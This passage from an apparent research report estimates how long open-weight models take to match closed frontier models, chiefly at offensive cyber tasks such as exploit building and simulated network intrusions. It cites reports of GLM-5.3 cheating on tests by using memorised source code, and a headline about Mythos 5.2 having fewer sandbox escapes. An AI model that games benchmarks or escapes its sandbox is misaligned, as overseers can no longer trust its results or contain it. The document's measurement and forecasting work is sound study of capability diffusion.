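CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, matched Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, in cybersecurity overall. But GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview, a closed model released only two months before it. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. On a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%.

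Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model. The average costs below are for the narrow tasks that both models in each pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Comparable open model | Cost per task |
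|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks five months later, but on the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model seven months older than DeepSeek's. Its low price is therefore most useful for short jobs that someone can repeat many times.

Lyptus Research put GLM-5, an earlier open model from Z.ai, 5.7 months behind closed models. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* compares models by the length of task they complete in half of attempts. The best closed models managed tasks that take an expert a little over three hours. Since 2024 this length has doubled every 5.7 months, which happens to equal the lag, so an open model that far behind can handle tasks about half as long.

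The same study shows that the testing budget can easily matter more than the lag. When the researchers reran the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, this time with ten million tokens, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent rate of progress, that much improvement would take about ten months. An attacker who spends more on an open model can make up some of its disadvantage, if extra attempts carry no risk of detection.

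### Kimi K3 narrows the gap

Moonshot opened its next model, Kimi K3, to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, compared it with GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the points on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2.

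The strongest closed models were still well ahead. They reached an average of 28.5 steps and achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Its 32% score came entirely from partial progress, which is of limited use to an attacker who needs a finished exploit.

Averages can also hide an occasional success. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The best of those four succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten. An attacker could keep trying against a network without defenders, but a real company might notice the failed attempts.

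### GLM-5.3 and the claim of parity

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks of safety work. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos 5 depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, is modestly stronger than its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

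| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (cause a crash) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (build an exploit, with points for progress) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (build a complete exploit within six hours) | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

GLM-5.3 performed equally well on tasks that required only a crash, but completed about half as many full exploits. According to KrASIA, Z.ai said its model was better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

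Still, the ExploitBench score in Z.ai's tests more than doubled in two months, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. KrASIA reports that the base model had not changed. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the gain came from further training, which included practice on security tasks in controlled environments. A developer with a large general model can evidently add considerable exploit-writing skill without building a new model.

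Anthropic made the strongest claim of parity. In its ExploitBench comparison, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, reported as 12% and 14% in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A difference of six could easily be chance. If this result is right, an open model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in under five months, counted from 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

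### Checking two interested companies

Z.ai and Anthropic both benefit if people believe that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos. Z.ai sells its models, and Baptista and Chen report that it presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Anthropic sells a competing product, and a dangerous open model makes Anthropic's restrictions look wise. Their agreement is weak evidence by itself. Z.ai's admission that its model was worse at full exploitation is more persuasive, because Z.ai had no commercial reason to admit this.

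Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the most detailed outside check, described in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute gave each model one attempt per flaw on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16 (52.1%), compared with 5.22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws (17%), slightly above the rate Anthropic had found.

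In the institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, far below its predecessor, because it never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings that control how the software passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose almost fourteenfold. They could not say which change mattered most. If they had stopped at the first result, they would have concluded that Z.ai's newer model was worse at writing exploits. An open model may score poorly simply because nobody has set it up properly yet, and anyone who downloads the weights can keep trying to improve the setup.

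CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at about 9.8 points, or 61%, but counted only the best of three attempts at each flaw. These outside scores are close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, though the testers used different settings. They support Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits for known flaws. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading US models, according to AsiaOne.

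GLM-5.3 did less well in tests by Irregular, a security firm whose tests OpenAI and Anthropic also use. Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks to carry out on simulated networks, based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and it had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks, though some of the scenarios were different.

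Irregular's figures also allow a rough comparison with Mythos Preview, which completed 29.2% of its individual runs on an earlier version of the test, according to Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios (23%) at least once. Its success rate over individual runs is probably much lower, and can't exceed 23% if every scenario had the same number of runs. So Mythos Preview appears to keep a clear lead in long attacks, unless the newer set of scenarios is harder.

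Irregular found another reason for caution about GLM-5.3's high scores. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, original code memorised in training helped the model identify what had changed. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3 over them, but tests built on public code are a poor measure of how well any model finds unknown flaws.

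ExploitBench has the same weakness, since the software flaws it uses are public. The test appeared after Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview but before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so only Z.ai could have tuned its model for this kind of task. Some of the apparent catching up may be specific to the test.

The open models' safeguards were too weak to prevent this kind of work, which reduces the closed models' lead for an attacker. CAISI and AISI tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers can't buy those versions.

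### Why the estimates differ

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scores on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Measured from August, that is about February, when Opus 4.6 was new. CAISI estimates a lag of four months, which goes back to April, the month of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Barry's estimate therefore matches the closed frontier before the April jump, while CAISI's matches the frontier after it.

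| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Length of task solved half the time | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several security tests combined | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity overall | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |
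| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Under 5 months, if the models are level |

When the best closed model's score jumps suddenly, a small difference in an open model's score can change its measured lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in February and 130 in April. An open model that scores 128 in August has matched only the February model, so its lag is six months. If it scored 130, its lag would be four months. GLM-5.3 may be in roughly this position. If so, Epoch AI and CAISI could largely agree about how good it is and still report lags that differ by two or three months.

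The choice of tests probably accounts for the rest. The original Cyber ECI included long attacks on simulated networks, where open models do worst. Anthropic's comparison used only ExploitBench, where the model works on one known flaw in one program. In the Japanese tests, that program ran without the other protections of a real browser, so exploiting it would not have been enough to take over a computer. However, GLM-5.3 can also write exploits outside such laboratory conditions. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that it built working exploits for Firefox from published security fixes.

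Open models therefore lag further behind the frontier when they have to do more of an attack alone. At finding and confirming known kinds of flaws, they were close to the frontier by the summer of 2026, and any remaining lag is too small for existing tests to measure. At building an exploit from a known flaw, the best estimate is that open models took about five months to match Mythos Preview. At long autonomous attacks, seven months is a reasonable estimate of GLM-5.2's lag, but the model it matched was from 2025. No published result shows an open model equalling Mythos Preview at such attacks, so the lag behind Mythos Preview was at least eight months by early December and still growing.

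Z.ai matched Mythos Preview on exploit development in five months, faster than the size of the April jump suggested. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, and open models normally trailed the trend by four to seven months, they should have needed about 11 to 14 months to catch up. The most likely explanation is Z.ai's rapid gain from extra training, though tuning for the test may have contributed. Mythos 5 was already well ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and in November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is better still at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

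### Open weights, but not yet a home tool

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But its 320 billion parameters would fill the memory of five top gaming graphics cards even when compressed, so most individuals would have to rent the computing power.

Computing costs are not a serious obstacle. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws took 74 hours and cost $679 in usage fees, or about $17 per flaw. Seven attempts ended in arbitrary code execution, so each complete success cost about $97, far less than a specialist's time would normally cost.

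The necessary skill is harder to acquire. The institute's own staff first got a score close to zero and had to examine the records to find out why. Someone without their training might have blamed the model and given up. ExploitBench also supplies the flaw, the patch and a working test system, all of which an attacker would have to obtain. The catch-up lag for building exploits at the level of Mythos Preview may have ended in August, but the diffusion lag probably had not ended by early December, eight months after the demonstration.

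## How long the lag is across all the cases

Half of the capabilities with known dates had an open equivalent within about ten months of their demonstration, and a consumer-grade version within about 15 months. Both figures come from only 14 cases, with lags ranging from one month to four and a half years.

### The cases side by side

The numbers in brackets are months since the demonstration. A ≤ marks an upper limit, used where an earlier open system may exist, and a dash means the date is unknown. The last column covers easy tools built on open systems.

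| Capability | Demonstration | First public service | Open equivalent | Consumer-grade | Easy tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap, many pictures | Nov 2017 | Mid-2019 | Dec 2017 (1) | Jan 2018 (2) | Mid-2019 (20) |
| Face swap, one photo | Nov 2018 | – | May 2023 (≤54) | May 2023 (≤54) | July 2025 (≤80) |
| Recognisable voice clone | June 2018 | – | Aug 2019 (14) | Aug 2019 (14) | – |
| Near-human voice clone (VALL-E) | Jan 2023 | Jan 2023 | Oct 2024 (21) | Oct 2024 (21) | By 2026 |
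| Better voice clone (Seed-TTS) | June 2024 | – | June 2026 (≤24) | June 2026 (≤24) | – |
| Images (DALL-E) | Jan 2021 | – | Mid-2021 (5) | Apr 2022 (≤15) | – |
| Realistic images (DALL-E 2) | Apr 2022 | Sept 2022 | Aug 2022 (4.5) | Aug 2022 (4.5) | Aug 2022 (4.5) |
| Photo editing (GPT-4o) | May 2024 | Mar 2025 | Aug 2025 (15) | Aug 2025 (15) | – |
| Short videos (Sora) | Feb 2024 | Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 (10) | Feb 2025 (12) | – |
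| Text (GPT-3) | May 2020 | Nov 2021 | Feb 2023 (33) | Mar 2023 (33) | – |
| Short programs (Codex) | July 2021 | June 2022 | Mar 2022 (8) | Aug 2022 (13) | – |
| Software repair (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Oct 2024 | Oct 2024 | July 2025 (≤9) | July 2025 (≤9) | – |
| Building exploits (Mythos Preview) | Apr 2026 | June 2026 | Aug 2026 (5) | Not yet (over 8) | Not yet (over 8) |
| Long autonomous attacks (Mythos Preview) | Apr 2026 | June 2026 | Not yet (over 8) | Not yet (over 8) | Not yet (over 8) |

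Language models could fill dozens of rows, because every new closed model starts another case. The table includes only models whose open equivalent and consumer-grade version each have a date or have not yet appeared, which excludes GPT-4. The service date for Mythos Preview is the launch date of Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards.

### The estimate

Thirteen of the 14 capabilities have an open equivalent. From shortest to longest, their lags are 1, 4.5, 5, 5, 8, 9, 10, 14, 15, 21, 24, 33 and 54 months. The median is 10 months, and the middle seven range from 5 to 21 months. The remaining capability, long autonomous attacks, has no open equivalent yet. If its lag turns out to be more than 14 months, the median of all 14 will be 12 months.

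Twelve capabilities have become consumer-grade, after 2, 4.5, 9, 12, 13, **14**, **15**, 15, 21, 24, 33 and 54 months. The median is 14.5 months, and it will rise to 15 if the two unfinished cases both take at least 15 months.

The two medians differ by about five months, but few capabilities took that long to get from one stage to the other. In eight of the 12 finished cases, the first open equivalent ran on a gaming computer immediately or within weeks. The other four took between one and ten months. GLM-5.3, which is too big for any gaming card, may take longer than any of them.

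Small changes in the evidence can move these medians. Using the early Copilot version of Codex as the standard raises the median for open equivalents from 10 months to 14. Counting XTTS as equal to VALL-E lowers the median to 9.

### How the starting date changes the result

In the table, each lag starts on the date someone first showed the capability at the quality that open developers later matched. Two other starting dates give very different lags.

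| Start of the count | Median time to an open equivalent | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| First paper or demo, at any quality | 19 months | 13 |
| First showing at equal quality | 10 months | 13 |
| First public service | 3 months | 9 |

Starting from the earliest paper or demo makes six of the 13 start dates earlier. Voice cloning, for example, then starts with Adobe's VoCo in 2016 or Google's paper in 2018, and realistic images start with the first DALL-E. The 19-month lag includes the time researchers spent improving the capability, so it measures how much warning society had.

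Measured from the first public service, the lag is three months, close to the catch-up lags Epoch AI reports for language models. In four of the nine cases, the open system was released before the service. A bank or school that starts preparing only when a product goes on sale therefore has little or no time before an open system is available.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The table shows no clear trend in the lag. The six capabilities demonstrated before 2022 took a median of 11 months to reach an open equivalent, and the seven later ones that have reached that point took a median of 10. For consumer-grade versions, the medians are 14.5 and 13.5 months, and two recent capabilities have yet to reach that stage. The longest lags are all in the older cases, but a capability first shown in 2024 could not have a 54-month lag by 2026.

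Whether the lag grew or shrank also depends on the kind of model. Lags for voice cloning rose from 14 months to 21, and the third was at most 24. Lags for text and code fell from 33 months to between five and nine. Most of that fall came between GPT-3 and Codex, which OpenAI demonstrated 14 months apart. Codex was less than a tenth of GPT-3's size, so it was much cheaper to match.

Better-measured series for language models also show different trends. AISI found that the general gap narrowed for a year and a half until January 2025, after which the trend depended on the test. Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 is slightly longer than its earlier average, whereas AISI's measure of the cybersecurity gap shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Cloutier and colleagues find that the lag halved from one generation to the next, but this result depends on which closed model represents each era. They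 represent one era by GPT-3.5 Turbo's 17-month lag, though in their own scores DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, in the same era, after about seven months.

The kind of developer that catches up with the frontier has clearly changed. A Reddit user, a master's student and a start-up built the early open face-swapping, voice and image tools. The open equivalents for photo editing, video and exploit building came from Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai, three Chinese companies with money and large research staffs. These companies can match capabilities that no hobbyist could afford to copy, which may be why the very long lags have disappeared. But the lag now depends on whether a few companies are willing to publish their models' weights.

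One company's decision to publish or withhold a model's weights can change the lag substantially. Meta, which released LLaMA and Llama 3.1, launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Muse Spark reached 155.1, above the 154.2 of GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model released almost four months earlier. Kimi K2.6, the best open model that month, trailed the frontier by eight and a half months on the same measure. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap by this strict measure would have halved. Alibaba has also kept some of its larger Qwen models behind an API.

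### Capabilities that never spread

All but one of the 14 capabilities have an open equivalent, partly because demonstrations that nobody copied are hard to find. If another four comparable demonstrations since 2017 never led to an open equivalent, there would be 18 cases, five of them unmatched. The median lag would rise from ten to 12 months to 18 months, and the share matched within two years would fall from 11 in 14 to 11 in 18. Four is a guess, and the median depends on how many failures are missing, but several capabilities reached the public in under six months regardless of that number.

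### A forecasting rule

The odds in this table are an inference from the cases, and none of the sources states them.

| | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases with an open equivalent | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| **Odds of an open equivalent, any new demonstration** | **25%** | **45%** | **70%** |
| **Odds of an open equivalent, new language-model skill** | **35%** | **75%** | **90%** |
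| **Odds of a consumer-grade version, any new demonstration** | **10%** | **25%** | **65%** |

The general odds are a little lower than the past shares because some capabilities may never spread. The higher odds for language models apply when an open developer is within about six months of the frontier on related tests. These higher odds draw on eight comparisons since 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the two Mythos Preview skills. Open models matched four of the eight within six months and seven within 14 months. The six-month odds are well below one half because most of these comparisons used public tests, and lags on private tests have been about four months longer.

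The odds of a match need updating the longer open models go without one. After eight months, open models had not equalled Mythos Preview at long autonomous attacks, though based on the odds for language models, a match would come by then in roughly half of cases. Given that delay, the chance of a match is about even by April 2027 and about four in five by April 2028.

GLM-5.3 can't be used to test a rule that it helped to set. But the same table drawn up on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would have had 12 cases, of which three had an open equivalent within six months and six within a year. Based on those cases, the chance of an open equivalent in exploit building within six months would have been one in four, so Z.ai was fast, but not astonishingly so.

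### How earlier forecasts fared

The most prominent forecast came from AISI. Andrew Strait, a senior official there, said on 4 June 2026 that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). He expected them to catch up with Mythos and a security version of GPT-5.5 within months. If the lag is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, open models would match it between early September and early November.

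The warning's timeline was nearly right for building exploits, though slightly too long, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, but it was too short for long attacks, which still had no match when the period ended. Strait's figure also measured the backward-looking gap, which is a poor guide to the forward-looking gap after a sudden jump.

*How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, published in April on the website Citizen Hacker, made a bolder forecast. It gave an 85% chance that downloadable models would match Mythos Preview at reasoning, software engineering and cybersecurity before the end of 2026. It noted that the time to reach parity with earlier models had shrunk from 440 days to 106. Another lag of 106 days would have ended on 22 July. The next day, UK AISI and CAISI published their finding that Kimi K3 could not complete a single exploit on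 ExploitBench. The forecast has a few weeks left to run, and Citizen Hacker counts parity only when downloadable models match Mythos Preview in all three skills. The forecast will probably fail unless its cybersecurity measure leaves out long attacks.

Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the time open models took to catch up with closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index, then extended the line until the lag reached zero. The forecast was half a joke, but the method is common. The predicted date has passed, and closed models still lead. Such a line slopes down too steeply if it leaves out the closed models that open models have not yet matched.

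In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that others commonly reproduce an API-only model's results within one to two years, and this has held up fairly well. Five of the closed demonstrations in the table that came after the estimate now have an open equivalent. Two of those equivalents took one to two years to appear, and the other three took five to ten months.

Several forecasts can't be scored because they don't give a date or name a test, so both sides can claim to have been right. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls that Anthropic wrote in April that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, but Anthropic gave no date. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 has crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures", which is true for building exploits but not for long attacks.

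*最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen compared 18 American and Chinese models at finding flaws and carrying out intrusions, and expects most of the other 17 to match the leader, Claude Mythos, within six months, by around March 2027. Mythos scored 80 points, and the runner-up, Grok 4.5, scored 49. Closing that gap in six months would be very fast for the models alone. But Booz Allen also found that a version of Claude Sonnet, which scored only 13 by itself, performed about as well as Mythos when connected to software that supplied hacking tools and kept it on task. If that result holds for open models, attackers may not have to wait for one that equals Mythos unaided, and lags measured between models alone are too long.

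## Falling costs of training and running a model

Capabilities would spread even if no company published or leaked a model, because training a model of any given quality gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyzes who benefits from this. Falling training costs help explain why other companies eventually match the leaders, but not why they often do so within months. Most individuals use models someone else trained, so the cost of running a model matters more to them.

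### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing for training. Better chips turn each dollar into more computing, and better algorithms turn the same computing into a better system. If *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*) is the number of operations that *i* dollars buy, and *f*<sub>a</sub> gives the performance those operations produce, then

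performance = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

As both functions rise over time, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. Every developer, including the richest, can also achieve more with the same budget, which they call the *performance effect*.

Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual cannot yet afford some AI capability. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller company, then the individual. By then the large company has moved on to more advanced capabilities. Under this model of falling costs, the biggest spenders will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability, though they may not notice it without thorough testing.

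GPT-3 and Mythos Preview fit this prediction, but face swapping doesn't, because a hobbyist could afford to develop it. Pilz and colleagues expect some exceptions among specialised models, and note that an early version of DeepMind's AlphaFold used about a thousandth as much computing power as GPT-3.

Leaders can also lose their advantage when a capability reaches a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Voice cloning may be close to one, since the best clones already score about as high for similarity as genuine recordings. Exploit writing shows no sign of a ceiling yet.

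The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers can use only models they train themselves. In practice, leaders raise their budgets and keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. But when a company publishes a model's weights, people who could not afford to train it still get the capability.

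### How long a follower has to wait

The access effect implies a waiting time if costs fall at a steady rate. Let *C* be what the first developer paid to reach a capability, *B* a follower's budget, and *r* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup>, and the follower can afford it once this equals *B*:

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*)

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If *r* is the factor by which the cost of training an equivalent model falls each year, a follower with $1 million would have to wait about 4.2 years if *r* is 3, and two years if *r* is 10. A budget of $10 million would halve both waits.

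Three older cases show how quickly better chips and better algorithms have together reduced the full cost of achieving the same result. Pilz and colleagues give the figures for image recognition and GPT-3, and Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's figures for GPT-2.

| Result | First cost | Later cost | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy on the ImageNet picture test | Over $1,000 in 2017 | $5 in 2021 | About 3.8 |
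| GPT-3's performance | At least $4.6 million in 2020 | A tenth as much in 2022 | About 3.2 |
| GPT-2's performance | $43,000 in 2019 | $73 in 2026 | About 2.5 |

### How fast costs are falling now

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress, or how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach the same capability, vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from three to 60 times less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and 50.

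The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tracked the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, then averaged the trends using subjective weights. Such trends often rest on a handful of models. They can also count only the computing used to train a small model and leave out the larger model whose outputs it learned from. The highest estimates may therefore include savings from copying larger models.

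Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He gives most weight to the cost of running models, so the estimate is a less direct guide to training costs.

Chips add a smaller gain than algorithms. Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Multiplying the yearly gains from algorithms and chips gives *r*.

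| Yearly gain from algorithms | *r*, including chips | Wait from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Tadepalli) | 3.7 | 3.5 years |
| 3 times (low end of *The Closing Window*) | 4.5 | 3.1 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 15 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 89 | 1 year |

An *r* between 4.5 and 15 is a reasonable working range for training. The older cases suggest the lower end, but they mostly predate the heavy use of AI-generated training data, which may have made costs fall faster.

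Developers who rent chips have not benefited from falling hardware costs. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median rental price of chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Amazon raised one of its prices for Nvidia's H100 from $5.19 an hour to $5.97 between August and October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. For someone renting the same chips throughout, *r* is therefore closer to the range of 3 to 10 that better algorithms alone would give.

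Small developers may also gain less from new algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computing power used. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. The experiments were tiny by industry standards, so the pattern may not hold at full scale. If it does, a single *r* is too optimistic for developers with small budgets.

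### Why followers arrive sooner than costs predict

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail the leader by 10 to 18 months if it only waited for costs to fall. But most estimates put the best open language models only four to seven months behind.

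| Follower's situation | Wait if *r* is 4.5 | Wait if *r* is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's budget | 18 months | 10 months |
| The same, with a budget growing 3.5 times a year | 10 months | 7 months |
| The same, with copying that cuts the cost to a third | 5 months | 4 months |

The second row assumes that followers' budgets grow as fast as frontier training costs. This is plausible because Epoch AI guesses that the overall computing gap between Chinese and American companies has changed little. The third row is an illustration based on Epoch AI's tentative view that training on a stronger model's outputs can make a developer several times as efficient. This row may count some copying twice when *r* is 15. The companies' total spending includes the cost of serving customers, so the gap in training budgets may be larger or smaller than tenfold.

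DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several tests 4.3 months after o1-preview was released. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing to train as the full o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. For falling costs alone to explain this, they would have to fall about 600-fold a year (*r* = 600), ten times even MIRI's estimate for algorithms. A better explanation is that OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek found a cheaper way to build one.

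Falling costs alone therefore can't explain lags of a few months. Followers must also have large and growing budgets or be able to copy some of the leader's work, and the fastest cases probably involve both. Even then, Epoch AI notes that a new training run might take three months. A follower can save time by building on a model it already has, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

Individuals would have to wait much longer to train such models themselves. A person with $10,000 would have to wait 3.4 to 6.1 years to afford a training run that initially cost $100 million. Consumer-grade versions arrive sooner because companies pay for the training and publish the weights, so users need only enough computing power to run the model.

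### How much memory a model needs

The main obstacle to running a large model at home is usually memory. A byte contains eight bits, so the space needed for a model's weights is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the voice model dots.tts takes up four gigabytes of memory and the small version of the image model FLUX.2 takes up eight, so either fits on a gaming graphics card.

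GLM-5.3 is far larger. Its model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 753 billion parameters, nearly all stored at eight bits each. The formula gives 753 gigabytes, and the published files total 756 gigabytes. That is almost 190 times as much as the voice model needs, and would fill the memory of 24 RTX 5090 gaming cards. The figure of 320 billion parameters is for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model that Vultr lists separately.

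According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, GLM-5.3 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. This greatly reduces the computation it needs, but not the memory, because the next token may require different parameters. A home user could keep some of the parameters in ordinary computer memory, but the model would run much more slowly.

### Quantization and small distilled models

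Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. A common method divides the weights into small groups and gives each group a scale *s*. It then replaces each weight *w* with a whole number *q*:

*q* = round(*w*/*s*), so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*

With four bits, *q* can take only 16 values, for example from −8 to 7. If *s* is 0.01, a weight of 0.034 is stored as 3, and the model later uses it as 0.03. PhalaCloud's *GLM-5.3-W4AFP8* describes a version that stores most of the model's weights this way, in groups of 128, and keeps the more sensitive parts at eight bits.

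The loss of quality can be very small. *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, a similar version by another developer, scored 90.3% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 89.7% for the original, a difference small enough to be chance. But short exam questions may not reveal errors that build up over a long hacking task.

At four bits, GLM-5.3's weights take up about 377 gigabytes, which requires 12 RTX 5090 cards to hold. Even at two bits, which allow only four values per weight, they would take up 188 gigabytes. Quantization can reduce a model's requirements from two gaming cards to one, but it can't make a model of this size fit on an ordinary home computer.

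The alternative is a model with fewer parameters. Distillation can give a small model some of a large one's ability by training it on the large model's outputs. DeepSeek did this by training several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on outputs from R1. The scores below are from Epoch AI, and the memory figures are calculated from the formula.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
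|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Over 300 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | Under 1 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on the easier mathematics but did little better than guessing on the four-option science questions. A small model can therefore keep a narrow skill while losing most of its teacher's broader ability. Epoch AI's Anson Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities. A model a hundred times smaller than GLM-5.3 would have about 7.5 billion parameters. A long cyberattack requires many skills at once, so it is probably among the last things a model of that size will do well.

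### When cheap hosting makes size irrelevant

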